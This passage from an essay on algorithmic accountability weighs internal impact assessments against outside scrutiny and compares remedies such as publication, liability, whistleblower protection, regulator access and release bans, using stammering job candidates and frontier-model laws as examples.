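An outside body doesn't automatically do better. Regulators often lack technical expertise and contact with the people affected. Journalists and academics can't see a company's design records or order it to change anything. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities to work out together what an adequate assessment covers. This is a sensible way to fill the gaps in knowledge, but it leaves open who decides when they disagree. Outside bodies also need oversight, and *Taking Algorithms to Courts* argues that the public should provide it and be able to challenge a lenient regulator in court.

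### Three replies in defence of internal work

Defenders of internal assessment can reply that it finds problems no outsider could. They are right about problems visible only inside the company, such as a flaw in a prototype or a decision to reject a better dataset as too expensive. The journalists who ran the bookcase test could examine only software already in use, which might have rejected thousands of people by then.

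They can also argue that publicity makes people less frank. Selbst expects companies to write vaguer reports if competitors and the public will read them. Fear of lawsuits adds to this. In a case against OpenAI, the plaintiff claims that a person at the company reactivated the account of a user who was harassing her. A lawyer commenting on the case for the Daily Journal said that a decision by a human "with full information" was significantly harder to defend. A cautious legal department could conclude that engineers should put less in writing. This danger is real, but it is mainly a reason to let a regulator read the file in confidence rather than to let nobody read it.

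The best reply to critics of internal assessment is that outside scrutiny needs internal records. Facebook's own researchers had studied Instagram's effects on teenagers, so the whistleblower Frances Haugen could tell the public that some of its features harmed them. Without that research, she would have had much less to reveal. Critics who want stronger outside control therefore have a reason to support internal assessment, as long as the company can't choose to stop doing it.

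### Which remedy repairs which premise?

Several remedies could make up for the premises that fail, though the developer can already act early without them.

| Remedy | Premise it mainly repairs | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company has reason to avoid harm | Customers, reporters and voters can react | The company may write less frankly |
| Liability | The company has reason to avoid harm | The company pays for harm it should have prevented | Victims may not know what happened or be able to prove it |
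| Whistleblower protection | The company will act on what it finds | Staff can take an ignored finding outside | Someone has to know and be willing to speak |
| A regulator's right to see the file | The company knows best | A second reader can spot gaps and compare companies | The file may be incomplete |
| A duty not to release | The company will act on what it finds | Managers can't overrule a failed test | It covers only harms that someone can define and test |

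US states have mostly chosen publication as the remedy for frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Critics can at least check whether a company has kept its published promises. In September 2026, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). But somebody still has to act on such a complaint. For companies with real trade secrets, Selbst suggests a compromise in which regulators read the full documents and publish what they have learned.

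**Liability** affects the calculation about the candidates who stammer. With £200,000 at stake, their chance of winning would have to rise from 5% to 25% before the £50,000 repair paid for itself. Metcalf and colleagues name three obstacles that keep the chance low in the US: missing documentation, the difficulty of showing a right to sue, and disputes over expert evidence. A rejected candidate may not know that software scored her. Better access to records can help a great deal. In the Netherlands, drivers used the EU's data protection law to make Uber and its competitor Ola disclose data about their work and explain how they used it. By contrast, Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied.

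**Whistleblower protection** is central to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019). Katyal expected little from legislators, so she looked for remedies inside companies, including codes of conduct and impact statements. Since trade secrecy keeps outsiders from examining most algorithms, employees may be the only people who can reveal that a company has ignored its own findings. They take a considerable risk in doing so. Christopher Wylie, who exposed Cambridge Analytica's use of millions of Facebook profiles, could have been sued for breaking his confidentiality agreements. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Even without those amendments, the law would not help an engineer at the interview company, because it concerns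 catastrophes.

**A regulator's right to see the file** discourages frankness the least. A regulator that has read files from ten makers of hiring software can ask the eleventh why it never tested how its software handles long pauses. But the regulator can't read what nobody wrote down, and officials who work closely with an industry may come to share its views. Embedded evaluators can learn some of what the file leaves out by talking to staff and watching the work, but so far they need the developer's consent.

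**A duty not to release** a product that fails a set standard is the only one of the five that doesn't rely on someone reacting to bad news. Selbst recommends minimum standards of this kind because companies can reshape a duty only where its wording is open to interpretation. A law could, for example, ban the sale of interview software if its rate of rejecting suitable candidates is more than 1.2 times as high for people who stammer as for others. The drawback is that companies may then make no effort to get below 1.2.

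Such a rule is much harder to write for frontier models, because there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Governments can still intervene case by case. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later, after the US government cited national security, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. But a developer can't design a model to meet a standard it learns about after launch.

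Even for hiring software, lawmakers can't limit how often it cuts off candidates who stammer until someone has noticed the problem and worked out how to measure it. The first person to notice may well be an engineer filling in the company's own assessment form, so people who prefer strict rules also have a reason to want it filled in honestly.
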